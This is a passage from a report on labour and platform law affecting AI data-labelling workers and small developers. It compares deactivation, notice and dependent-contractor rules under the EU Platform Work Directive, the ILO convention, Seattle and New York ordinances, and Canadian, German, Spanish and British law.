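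Uncertain demand is a better defence. A contractor firm cannot promise work that no client has ordered, and Appen had no warning that Google would end its contract. If every firm had to guarantee hours, it would probably recruit fewer people and give each more hours, which would help those who live on the work but exclude many who want only a few hours. This defence applies only to the amount of work offered. It does not excuse Remotasks for failing to pay people for tasks they had already finished.

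### Which company should owe the duty

Kenyan courts have been dealing with this question since content moderators who moderated Facebook for Sama sued Meta. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and they work under a chain of contracts similar to that of data workers. After Meta moved the work from Sama to another contractor, Majorel, the moderators' lawyers alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. If that is true, Meta controlled whether these people could work for a different contractor, which is the kind of power that employers have.

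Meta replied that it was not the moderators' employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In 2023 a Kenyan employment court allowed the claims to go ahead, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024. The rulings require Meta to answer the claims but do not decide whether it owes the moderators compensation. The Oversight Lab warned in April 2026 that a business law bill passed by Kenya's Senate would give technology companies immunity from claims over rights violations.

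There are good reasons to place a duty on the contractor firm, which knows who the workers are, what they have earned and why it closed an account. An AI company usually has no such records, and it could not predict its liability if it owed a duty to everyone a contractor recruited. The Californian court's concern about unlimited claims in the bank's home loan case also applies here.

A contractor firm can't warn its workers that a contract is ending before its client tells it. If the law had required Appen to pay the workers on its Google contract for two months after Google ended it, this would have cost about $10 million, assuming all of Appen's direct costs on the contract were pay. That is almost half the gross profit Appen made from Google in a year. Appen could have asked Google to cover that risk in the contract, but Google provided a third of its revenue, so Appen was in a poor position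 to insist.

It therefore makes more sense to place each duty on the company that makes the decision. The AI company would have to give the contractor firm notice before ending a project, except in emergencies such as the Mercor breach, and the contractor firm would have to tell workers within a day or two. The contractor firm would also owe workers the pay they have earned, reasons for closing an account and a way to appeal. If the AI company cancelled without notice, it would pay workers for a short period of lost work through the contractor firm, which already has their payment details. For a project with 5,000 people earning $21 an hour for 29 hours a week, two weeks' pay would cost about $6 million.

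Workers would need to know which AI company they were working for to enforce any of this. Secrecy also complicates rules that protect self-employed people who earn most of their income from one client. A worker who earns half from Mercor and half from Surge appears to depend on two firms, but if both projects belong to Meta, all the income depends on Meta. The EU's directive on platform work deals with intermediaries between a platform and its workers, such as HireArt, whereas the AI company is the platform's customer. A contractor firm could tell each worker the client's name in confidence without revealing anything about the model, and the worker could then see whether working through a second platform made them less dependent on one client.

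## Platform-worker law: the EU directive and city rules on deactivation

Data workers, like delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, get their tasks through software that also tracks and grades their work. The most detailed law on this kind of work is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), often called the Platform Work Directive. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write certain rights into their own laws. Seattle and New York City have passed narrower laws about deactivation. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work in June 2026.

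### What counts as a digital labour platform

Under the directive, a company is a digital labour platform if it provides a service at the recipient's request and at least partly by electronic means, such as a website or an app; if organising paid work by individuals is a necessary and essential part of that service; and if it uses automated systems to monitor those individuals, or to make or support decisions about them. The definition excludes services that mainly share assets, such as flats, or help people resell goods. The directive applies wherever the company is based, as long as people do the work in the EU.

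A data-labelling platform such as Outlier appears to meet all four conditions. People do its tasks through a website, and the definition expressly includes online work. AI companies order the data, which the platform could not deliver without people to label it. The use of automated systems must be shown for each firm, but the screenshots and automatic pay deductions that Steve McKinney alleged against Scale in California would qualify.

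A contractor firm could argue, weakly, that it sells finished datasets, much as a translation agency sells translations, and organises work only to produce them. But to meet the condition, organising the work need only be an essential part of the service. Few courts are likely to have considered the point yet.

The AI company that orders the data would probably count as a platform only if it recruited and paid raters through its own website. The directive also does not cover a downstream business, which buys from a provider rather than working for it, or a sole builder whose GPT nobody commissioned. It protects only work done in the EU, so a person labelling images in Nairobi for a San Francisco firm lacks the rights of someone doing identical tasks for the same firm in Lisbon.

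### The presumption of employment

A self-employed person who believes the platform is their employer can ask a court or public authority to decide, and the label in the contract is not decisive. The person first has to show facts that indicate "direction and control" under national law. For a data worker, these might be fixed rates, time limits on each task and software that monitors their screen. The law then presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise.

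Unlike the directive, California's ABC test does not require the worker to show any control first. The directive partly makes up for this requirement by requiring that courts be able to order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Otherwise, a worker who suspects that software is cutting their pay would struggle to prove it.

The presumption of employment does not apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a member state chooses to extend it to them. For people already working for a platform on 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date, so it will not help them claim back pay for earlier work.

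The presumption of employment could still affect many people. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites official estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms and that platforms wrongly treat about one in five of them as self-employed, which would be more than eight million people. Some workers have won employee status without the presumption. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the delivery company Glovo's riders were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

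### Closing an account: who decides, and who explains

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, though software may still flag the account and recommend closing it. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, with the training and authority to override them, and may not punish those staff for doing so.

If an automated system made or supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss the facts. The worker may then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

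Suppose a platform closes the account of a data worker in Milan on 1 March, with immediate effect. She earns €400 a week from the platform, which must give her its reasons that day. If she asks for a review on 4 March, the platform must reply by 18 March, by which time she will have lost nearly €1,000. But the directive also requires the platform to correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, which here means by 15 March. The deadline for correcting the mistake can therefore pass before the deadline for answering the complaint, and national laws will have to deal with the mismatch. She could claim those lost earnings under a separate right to redress, which covers damage from a breach of the directive.

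That right depends on a breach, and the directive does not list acceptable reasons for closing an account. A platform that has a person make the decision, explains it honestly and answers the request for review on time may have complied even if the reason was petty. An employee could turn to national dismissal law, but a self-employed worker might have nothing else to rely on.

The platform conducts the review itself, a weakness that Belo's case exposed. Member states must also provide impartial dispute resolution, but that takes longer. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on automated decisions and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for serious breaches of the EU's data protection regulation.

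The directive does not require platforms to give notice before closing an account, and the reasons may arrive the same day. It also does not guarantee anyone work. A data worker whose queue is empty because software ranked them low can demand an explanation, since the directive covers automated decisions about access to tasks. If the queue is empty because Meta cancelled the project, they will probably learn, at most, that it was cancelled.

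### Which rights the self-employed share

The directive separates "platform workers", who have or are deemed to have an employment relationship, from "persons performing platform work", who include the genuinely self-employed. Most of its rules on automated management protect both groups.

| Protection | Employees | Genuinely self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| A human takes decisions to suspend or close accounts | Yes | Yes |
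| Written reasons, review within two weeks, correction or compensation | Yes | Yes, unless they are "business users" |
| Limits on data use, such as a ban on inferring emotional state | Yes | Yes |
| Right to take ratings and reviews elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from being cut off for using these rights | Yes | Yes |
| Health and safety duties on the platform | Yes | No |
| Consultation of representatives about new automated systems | Yes | No |
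| Minimum wage, paid leave and dismissal rules in national law | Yes | Generally no |

A separate 2019 EU regulation covers business users, meaning people or firms that sell to consumers through an online marketplace. The exclusion could apply to a self-employed driver who carries passengers through an app, but it should not apply to a data worker, whose work goes to an AI company rather than consumers.

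Workers' right to take their ratings to another platform could directly reduce their dependence. A worker with three years of good reviews on one data-labelling platform normally starts with none on the next. The directive requires the platform to provide these records free of charge and send them to a third party on request, but competing platforms do not have to consider them.

Platforms must also tell public authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them and, on request, how many hours regular workers put in and what they earn on average. For data work, these figures would be far better evidence of economic dependence than the number of sign-ups a contractor firm advertises.

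### Where national law stood in early December 2026

Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline. Haász (2026), citing EUobserver on the Hungarian news site 444 on 4 December, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December, without Lithuania. Either Lithuania acted at the last moment or they missed it.

About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France was drafting a law, but its labour minister had said the law would be late.

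Under settled EU case law, workers in countries that are late implementing the directive generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. A worker may also be able to sue the state for losses its delay caused, but neither route would get a closed account reopened within two weeks.

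The European Commission can take states that are late in putting a directive into national law to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delay over the whistleblower directive, and Spain €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day for delay over the directive on parental and carers' leave. The daily penalty comes to about €7 million a year, which is not much pressure on a national government.

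Older law covers part of the gap. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The fine came before the directive's deadline, so it presumably rests on the EU's data protection regulation, which already restricts decisions that software makes alone. noyb's October complaints over Outlier also rely on data protection law.

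### The ILO's convention

The ILO adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026), by the employment law firm Littler, counts 38 abstentions and reports that the United States voted against the convention.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to both online and local work, whatever a worker's employment status. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds covered. The convention's rules on deactivation are weaker than the EU's. When an automated system generates a decision, workers may ask for a written explanation and, "as appropriate", a review, both without unreasonable delay. The platform must have "appropriate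 human involvement", but a human does not have to make the decision. The convention bans deactivation only when the grounds are discriminatory or otherwise unlawful, and it does not require notice.

Its advantage over the EU directive is its wider reach. If Kenya ratified it, Kenya would have to apply it to platforms operating there and to people working there, including those who label data for American companies. Kenya would also have to ensure that platforms paid workers everything owed under their contracts on time, which Remotasks workers said had not happened to them.

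The convention is not yet binding. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so mid-2027 at the earliest, and it will bind only countries that have ratified it. Those countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they run into serious difficulties.

### Seattle

Seattle's deactivation ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. Mondaq's *Additional Protections for Seattle App-Based Workers Take Effect on January 1, 2025* explains that the ordinance applies to companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide. The ordinance treats any block on a worker's access, permanent or temporary, as a deactivation.

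In Seattle, a company must publish a policy that states what can lead to deactivation, and its rules must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Before closing an account, it must investigate, let the worker take part, and be able to show that the worker more likely than not broke the policy. Workers are entitled to 14 days' notice, the specific incidents behind the decision, and all the records the company relied on, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance SMC 8.40 Notice of Rights*. The company may deactivate a worker immediately for egregious misconduct or where the law requires it.

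A worker first appeals to the company and can then complain to the city or sue. Until 31 May 2027, the city can enforce only certain procedural requirements, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The office can act if a company fails to send a notice, for example, but a worker who received every document and disputes what they show will probably have to go to court. Figures on how many workers have got their accounts back under the ordinance are hard to find.

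Uber and Instacart tried to stop the ordinance, but in March 2026 a federal appeals panel upheld a lower court's refusal to block it, according to the city's announcement, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

### New York City

New York's law on ride-hailing drivers, Local Law 52 of 2026, would have gone further, but it has never been in force, so it has no enforcement record. The City Council passed it in January 2026 over a veto by the outgoing mayor, Eric Adams. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024) summarises the original bill, which would bar Uber and Lyft from deactivating a driver without just cause or a genuine economic reason, unless the law required it. Drivers would get advance notice, which the final law set at 14 days, except in cases such as fraud, account sharing or violence. They could appeal to the city's consumer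 and worker protection department or go to court, and challenge deactivations going back to 2019.

On 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods blocked its enforcement while the companies' lawsuits continue. The US Constitution limits a state or city's power to interfere with existing contracts, and in the judge's view the law "protects a narrow class of drivers" and does not serve a broad enough public interest to justify impairing the companies' contracts so severely (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*). Unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift the block (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*).

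A companion law for delivery workers, Local Law 34, is due to take effect in January 2027. Lebowitz (2026) reports in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* that it requires reasons for deactivation, progressive discipline, an independent appeal and 120 days' notice of a permanent deactivation. The driver law requires only 14 days' notice. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop Local Law 34 on 28 October 2026, and Amazon pointed out that a judge had already blocked the law for drivers.

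### The platforms' objections

The companies argue that explaining a deactivation helps people who cheat. In its complaint over the delivery law, Uber says couriers could use the details to avoid its fraud detection. Instacart adds that even limited detail can reveal which customer complained. This is plausible for a shopper who delivered three orders that day, and it is a problem for Seattle's rule that the worker receive every record. The EU's rule is less demanding because the platform must give precise reasons but need not attach its files. A court that orders disclosure must also be able to protect confidential evidence.

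Safety seems to have been the most influential objection in New York. Uber argued that the notice period would leave dangerous drivers on the road for two weeks. The law has an exception for egregious misconduct, but Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), an opinion article against the law, points out that the exception requires "imminent danger" and that the council rejected broader wording. The exception might not clearly cover a driver whom several passengers have accused of harassment over a month. A wider exception, or a short paid suspension while the company investigates, would address most of this concern.

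Los Deliveristas Unidos, a New York organisation of delivery workers, argues that deactivation is a safety issue because the threat of it pressures couriers to ride faster. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because they feared refusing would lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

The cost objection depends on how many deactivations are mistaken, and nobody has measured that well. Even counts of all deactivations vary widely. Reason reports that New York planned a $73.4 million office to enforce the driver law, and that Uber deactivated only about 1% of its drivers. If Lyft's rate was similar, the two companies together deactivated just under 900 people, and the office would cost more than $80,000 for each of them, which is hard to defend. But according to Quartz (2026), Uber said in its own complaint that over 12,000 drivers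 deactivated since July 2019 could ask to return, or about 1,700 a year from Uber alone. Spread over all 12,000, the office would cost about $6,100 per driver. The 1% figure may cover a period with fewer deactivations, or leave out some kinds of deactivation.

Rates also differ between companies. Lebowitz reports that Instacart deactivated about 5% of its New York workers in the past year, roughly 600 people, and that Amazon, which calls deactivations rare, puts its own rate at 2.9%, or about 2,100 people. If every Instacart worker had a 5% chance of deactivation each year, about one in seven would lose an account within three years.

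Some of those decisions are certainly wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said they had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The figures are based on workers' own reports to an organisation that campaigns for them, and they may not hold in New York. They also partly support the platforms' case, since workers who were cleared had some way to get a decision changed. They don't show how long that took or how much pay workers lost while waiting.

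The objections apply unevenly to data work. A notice period would put few people at risk, because people who label images don't carry passengers. Protecting confidential information is a better reason to cut off access quickly, as it was after the breach at Mercor, but it doesn't justify stopping pay. Fraud is probably a bigger problem than in delivery, since one person can run several accounts or paste in a chatbot's answers, and a customer cannot see who did the work. If a data-labelling firm had to disclose every signal it used to catch copied answers, as Seattle's rule would require, it would show workers how to avoid detection. Under the EU's rule, it could tell the worker which tasks looked copied and let them respond without revealing its detection method.

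## Dependent contractors in Canada, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom

The EU directive's presumption of employment can reclassify a platform worker as an employee, but it doesn't help someone who is genuinely self-employed and gets most of their income from one client. Several countries have created a status between employee and self-employed. The Law Commission of Canada grouped the British "worker", the "parasubordinate" worker of some civil-law countries and the Canadian "dependent contractor" as ways of extending labour protection to people who look self-employed. When the client stops sending work, a person with this status can be owed two years' pay in Ontario but almost nothing in Britain.

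### Canada: from Arthurs to the courts

Lawyers usually trace the idea of the dependent contractor to Harry Arthurs's Canadian study *The Dependent Contractor* (1965), whose subtitle refers to the legal problems of "countervailing power". A truck driver who owns the truck but hauls for a single company has little chance of changing the company's rates alone. Drivers could resist together, but each is legally a separate business, and competition law generally forbids businesses to agree on prices.

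Ontario's Labour Relations Act lets dependent contractors bargain collectively. A dependent contractor is someone who works for pay, depends economically on the person they work for and owes that person duties, in a position closer to an employee's than to an independent contractor's. People can qualify whether or not they own their tools or vehicle. *Dependent Contractors and the Ontario Labour Relations Board* (Walchuk, 2025) traces the board's use of the concept from the late 1970s to the gig economy.

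The right to notice developed separately, in the courts. Ontario judges had recognised an intermediate status as early as 1936, and the Ontario Court of Appeal confirmed it in *McKee v. Reid's Heritage Homes* (2009). Elizabeth McKee had sold houses for one builder for 18 years, through her own company and on commission, and had hired agents to help her. In 2005 the builder told her that she and her agents would become its direct employees. She agreed in return for a guaranteed number of sales over two years, but the builder never provided the guarantee. She turned down a six-month engagement and sued for wrongful dismissal.

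The builder argued that she was a dependent contractor, entitled to only limited notice. The court agreed that the category existed but held that she was an employee, and it left her award of 18 months' pay in place.

Caselaw.Ninja's *Dependent Contractor* reproduces the passages that set out the test. A judge first decides whether the person is an employee or a contractor by looking at whether they work only for the company, who controls the work, who provides the tools, who bears the financial risk, and whose business the work belongs to. McKee's builder chose which houses she could sell, set the prices and provided the model homes she sold from. If the person is a contractor, the judge then decides whether they are a dependent one, which depends on whether they work only, or almost only, for that client.

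### How near "almost only" has to be

Lawrence and Marilyn Keenan supervised kitchen installations for Canac Kitchens. Canac hired them in 1976 and 1983, then told them in 1987 that their employment was ending but they could continue as independent contractors, according to Mondaq's *What if your independent contractor is really a dependent contractor*. They kept working as before until Canac closed in 2009 without giving them notice or pay in place of notice.

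The Keenans had worked for another company towards the end of their time with Canac, with Canac's knowledge, but this did not defeat their claim. According to Mondaq's *The final word on dependent contractors*, the Court of Appeal in 2016 looked at the whole history of the relationship, which had lasted about 32 years for one and 25 for the other and had been exclusive for all but two of those years. It upheld an award of 26 months' notice. Affleck Greene McMurtry's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2016) gives the amount as $125,000 each, or about $4,800 a month.

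Barbara Thurston had a much weaker case. She was a lawyer in sole practice who worked for Ontario's Office of the Children's Lawyer for 13 years under a series of fixed-term agreements, according to BLG's *Ontario Court of Appeal Provides New Guidance in Assessing Dependent Contractor Status* (2019). She had her own office and staff, and the Office promised her no minimum amount of work. It also reserved the right to end the agreement at any time without liability, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Exclusive or Near-Exclusive Economic Dependence Determinative of Dependent Contractor Status*.

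Thurston, an Ontario lawyer, got an average of 39.9% of her billings from a government law office. A lower court found that she was a dependent contractor, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2019, so she got no notice. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario lawyer had several agreements renewed with law office over 13-year period*, the court accepted that losing the work would have had a substantial effect on her income, but did not think this made her dependent. Its standard was "substantially more than 50%" of income, as the employment lawyer Chris Justice reports in *Dependent contractor status requires 'substantially more than 50%' of income*. The government had also argued that Thurston made herself dependent, but Justice notes that the court did not need to decide whether that mattered. A developer who could have built for two AI models and chose one would face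 the same argument.

### How Ontario judges set the notice

Ontario has no formula for reasonable notice. Miller Thomson's *Exceptional notice period assessed for dependent contractors* lists age, length of service and the character of the work among the factors, and says very few awards exceed 24 months. In the leading case, from 1960, the court also considered the availability of similar work. Judges apply the same method to dependent contractors as to employees, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal approves 26 months notice for contractors*. The Keenans' award was unusually long because of their age and length of service, and because they had been Canac's public face for a generation and had earned their income from Canac for their entire working lives.

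Ontario courts tailor notice to the individual more than any AI provider does. A judge tries to estimate how long a particular contractor will need to find other work, whereas Anthropic gives every customer of a retiring model at least 60 days, whether the customer needs three days or eight months to move. The drawback of Ontario's approach is that neither side knows the notice period until a court sets it or they settle.

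The right is also easy to lose, because reasonable notice applies only where the contract has no valid termination clause. Employment statutes limit how far such a clause can reduce an employee's notice, but a dependent contractor may have no statutory minimum. A data-labelling platform whose terms let it close accounts at any time might therefore owe a dependent contractor very little notice.

### Germany: more than half of the income

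German law calls self-employed people in this position "employee-like persons". They control their own time and do not belong to the client's organisation, but they depend on the client economically and need protection much as an employee does. *Tarifvertragliche Regelungen für arbeitnehmerähnliche Personen nach dem Tarifvertragsgesetz* (2016), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out the test for this status in the law on collective agreements.

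The person must do the work personally and essentially without employees. They must also work mainly for one client or get more than half of their earnings from it, averaged over the last six months if nobody can predict the share. For artists, writers and journalists, a third is enough. Companies in the same group count as one client, and income from rent or investments does not count. A framework agreement under which the client places individual orders can create the necessary dependence, and task platforms operate in roughly this way.

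In Germany, employee-like persons get statutory minimum paid leave, protection from discrimination and harassment, access to the labour courts, and a notice period when the client ends the relationship. As of October 2016 they had no right to the minimum wage, and they generally lack an employee's protection against unjustified dismissal. Their unions may negotiate collective agreements, but the research service found that only freelancers at public broadcasters and newspapers had made much use of this.

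An older German law may suit data workers better. The Home Work Act protects people who work at home, or in another place of their choosing, on orders from a business. According to the Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (2025), a regional authority that oversees such work, home workers must also leave the commercial use of their results to the client, as people who label images do. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held in *9 AZR 305/15* (2016), a case about a programmer, that skilled white-collar jobs can also count as home work.

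Once home work has lasted four weeks, either side must give two weeks' notice to end it, and the period is longer where one client provides most of the work (Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen, 2019). German law also guarantees the worker's pay during the notice period, even if the client sends no work. The Federal Labour Court confirmed this in the case of a self-employed engineer and programmer (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *Heimarbeit*, 2019). His client had decided to wind itself up and gave him no projects from December 2013, but the relationship did not formally end until April 2016. A notice period without guaranteed pay would be nearly useless to a data worker, because the platform could keep the account open but send no work.

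Some platform workers qualify as employees and so do not need a middle category. In *9 AZR 102/20* (2020), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held that a man who took small jobs through an app was an employee. He checked how shops and petrol stations displayed branded products, working about 20 hours a week and earning an average of €1,749.34 a month from the platform.

### Spain: at least three quarters

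Spain created its middle category in a 2007 statute on self-employed work. An economically dependent self-employed worker must receive at least 75% of their earnings from one client (BOE, 2007), a threshold repeated in the implementing decree (BOE, 2009). The worker may not subcontract the work or, with exceptions such as cover for parental leave, employ anyone. They must organise the work in their own way, use their own equipment where it matters economically, bear the risk of the business, and work differently from the client's employees. People who run a shop or an office open to the public cannot qualify.

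The contract must be in writing and the parties must register it. If the client refuses to sign one, the worker can, after a month, ask a labour court to recognise the status, but recognition takes effect only from the date the client received the request. A worker who first raises the matter after the client has ended the relationship is therefore probably too late.

Those who qualify get 18 working days off a year. The client may end the contract for a justified reason, with the notice that the contract or custom requires, and owes compensation if it has no such reason. If no agreement fixes the amount, a judge considers how long the contract had left to run, how much notice the client gave, and what the worker had invested in the job. No other country covered here explicitly includes that investment in the calculation. Including it reduces the scope for hold-up, because a client that induces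 a worker to buy equipment and then ends the contract may have to pay for it. However, the contract may list other grounds for ending it, which are valid unless clearly abusive.

The statute also lets any self-employed person whom a contractor has not paid claim from the main business, up to the amount that business still owes the contractor. The 75% threshold does not apply to these claims. If the rule covers data work, an unpaid labeller working for a contractor in Spain could claim directly from the AI company, provided the company still owed the contractor money.

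### The United Kingdom: control, with no income threshold

British employment law distinguishes employees, independent businesses, and an intermediate group called "workers". A worker has agreed to do work personally for somebody who is not a client or customer of the worker's own business. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court applied this definition to drivers who found passengers through Uber's app. Uber argued that it was only a booking agent and that each driver worked for the passengers.

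The six judges unanimously rejected Uber's argument. They looked at how the work was organised, and held that the written contract was not even the starting point because Uber had drafted it and no driver could negotiate it. They reasoned that if a company's wording could decide whether the law protected its workers, the people who most needed that protection would go without it.

Uber set the fares, dictated the contract terms and took a 20% fee from the drivers who brought the case. It hid the destination until pickup and logged drivers out for ten minutes if they declined too many trips. It removed drivers whose average rating stayed below 4.4, and it prevented drivers from building up their own customers. As a result, drivers could earn more only by working longer.

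The drivers therefore had a right to the minimum wage, paid leave and protection for whistleblowers. These rights covered the time they spent logged in and ready to drive in their licensed area, as well as the trips themselves. But only employees can claim unfair dismissal, so Uber kept most of its power to deactivate drivers. The court also did not decide what would happen if a driver was logged in to a competitor's app at the same time. A data worker waiting for tasks on two websites might struggle to claim the waiting time from either.

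### The risk of downgrading employees

The main criticism of middle categories is that they let employers save money by classifying employees as something else. A company that could not plausibly call its staff independent businesses might still be able to put them in the middle category. OnLabor's *A new category of worker for the on-demand economy* suggested that the United States might need to experiment with such a category, if it protected workers sufficiently.

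Italy is often cited as a warning against creating a category between employee and self-employed. Its law had long recognised "coordinated and continuous" collaborators, who were formally self-employed. Clients paid lower social contributions for them than for employees, and companies used these contracts for ordinary jobs. In 2003 the government tried to stop this by requiring each contract to be tied to a specific project. In 2015 it abolished the project contract and extended employment rules to collaborators whose work the client organises. Similarly, in Spain, the courier who won recognition as an employee in the 2020 Glovo case had been working under a contract for the economically dependent self-employed.

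The Canadian cases also give the criticism some support. Canac turned two employees, the Keenans, into contractors and changed little else about their work. According to The Law of Work, a Canadian legal blog, there was a strong argument that they had been employees throughout. In McKee's case, the builder wanted the middle category because it expected to owe her less.

The Ontario court drew dependent contractors only from workers who would otherwise be independent contractors. Because a judge must first ask whether the person is an employee, the new category should not take anyone out of employee status. Spain's rule against working in the same manner as the client's employees has a similar purpose, and under the preamble to its statute, economic dependence must never mean dependence on the client's organisation. But such conditions make the category hard to use. A 2008 critique, *La regulación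 del trabajo autónomo económicamente dependiente en la Ley 20/2007*, called the Spanish category extremely complex and proposed changes.

The reply is sound in court, but most workers never sue. The Glovo courier and the Keenans got their status corrected only years after the companies had chosen it for them. How much damage a false label does depends on what the employer saves by it. Canac saved nothing on notice in the end, because the court calculated the Keenans' notice as it would have for employees. A British firm has more to gain from treating an employee as a worker, because it avoids the law on unfair dismissal unless somebody challenges the classification.

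### A worked example: 60% from one platform

A hypothetical data worker earns $5,000 a month rating AI answers, $3,000 (60%) from one platform and $2,000 from unrelated clients. The platform sets the pay, tracks the work and then stops sending tasks. The worker has no employees. The table is based on the assumption that no court has found the worker to be the platform's employee.

| Status | Does the worker qualify? | Protection when the work stops |
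|---|---|---|
| Ontario: dependent contractor | Probably not, since 60% is hardly "substantially more" than 50% | None, or reasonable notice if a judge accepts 60% |
| Germany: employee-like person | Yes, if the six-month average stays above half and the worker needs an employee's protection | A notice period and access to the labour courts |
| Germany: home worker | Probably | Notice with secured pay |
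| Spain: economically dependent self-employed | No, $750 a month short of the threshold | Only what the contract promises |
| United Kingdom: worker | Probably, because of the platform's control | No right to claim unfair dismissal |

The amounts at stake are modest in Germany and possibly large in Ontario. For a worker earning $3,000 a month, four weeks' secured pay under the German home-work rules would be about $2,770. If an Ontario judge found the worker to be a dependent contractor and set four months' notice, the award would be $12,000, less what the worker earned elsewhere because the platform's work had stopped.

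Fixed thresholds produce odd results. If the Spanish worker's other clients cut their orders from $2,000 to $1,000, the platform's share of the worker's income would rise to exactly 75%, and the worker would meet the income condition only after losing a fifth of their income. A worker who finds more clients to reduce the risk loses the protection once the platform's share falls below 75%. Ontario reduces this problem by looking at the whole history of the relationship, so a person who worked only for the platform for six years and recently took on a second client might still succeed.

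The answer also depends on which companies count as one client. Suppose the remaining $2,000 came from a second platform in the same corporate group. German law would add the two platforms' payments together and treat the worker as wholly dependent on one client. It would not combine payments from unrelated platforms such as Mercor and Surge, even if both sold the work to Meta.

### Where the doctrines stop: a sole developer

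A developer who works alone might also earn $5,000 a month, all of it from subscriptions to an app that runs on one provider's model, and pay that provider $400 a month for API access. If the provider closes the account, the app stops working and the developer's whole income is at risk, compared with 60% of the data worker's. By share of income, the developer is more dependent than the data worker, but fits none of the four countries' middle categories.

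The German and Spanish tests measure the share of a person's earnings that a client pays, which is 0% here because the provider pays the developer nothing. Ontario's labour statute requires a dependent contractor to perform work or services for another person in return for pay, and the developer does no work for the provider. The German home-work rules don't apply because the developer sells the results personally instead of leaving their use to the provider. In Britain, the developer is the provider's customer, which is the reverse of the relationship in the definition of a worker.

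The British judges in Uber's case compared it with two others in which money also flowed from the individual to the firm. In one, about 225 minicab drivers paid a company called Amber Cars a weekly fee for access to its booking system and kept their fares. In the other, a dancer paid a nightclub for each night she performed and negotiated her own payments with the guests. Both claims failed, and the judges treated both cases as different from Uber's. They did not endorse the minicab decision, but said that if it was right, it had to be because Amber Cars earned nothing from individual trips.

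The judges compared Uber with hotel booking websites, where each hotel sets its own prices and competes on what it offers. They regarded the hotels as independent businesses, even though the website collects the payment, takes a fee and imposes some standards. A developer with their own app resembles the hotels more than the drivers. An AI provider earns money from every request, but it does not set the app's price, choose its customers or stop the developer from talking to them.

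A sole builder who sells only through a provider's store could be closer to an Uber driver. If the store fixed the price, collected the money, decided which users saw the product and barred the builder from contacting them, the builder would have several of the same complaints. But the builder would still have to show that making and maintaining the product was work done for the provider. The property firm from the earlier examples could not make this case, because it has six people and the British, German and Spanish categories all expect the claimant to do the work personally.

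## What EU law requires online platforms and cloud services to give business customers

Labour laws do not cover a firm that buys access to a model, but some EU laws protect businesses as customers. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, protects businesses that sell to consumers through another company's online platform. Legislators adopted it because small businesses increasingly depended on platforms to reach consumers, and platforms could use their superior bargaining power to treat those businesses unfairly. It has applied since July 2020.

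### Notice, reasons and complaints

Under the P2B Regulation, a platform must give its business users at least 15 days' notice of any change to its terms. The notice must be longer if they need to make technical or commercial adjustments, such as reprogramming their products because the platform is removing a feature. They may leave during the notice period. A change made without proper notice is void, so a business can insist on the old terms.

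If a platform removes or restricts a single product, it must give the seller its reasons by the time the decision takes effect. If it closes the seller's whole account, it must do so at least 30 days before. In both cases it must cite the specific facts, including the contents of any third-party complaint, and the ground in its terms that it relies on. Anthropic's vague email to Belo would not have met this standard.

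The two rules do not clearly cover the suspension of a whole account. A court would probably treat it as a suspension of every product in the account, which requires reasons the same day but no notice. A platform could then avoid the 30 days' notice, at least for a while, by calling a closure a suspension.

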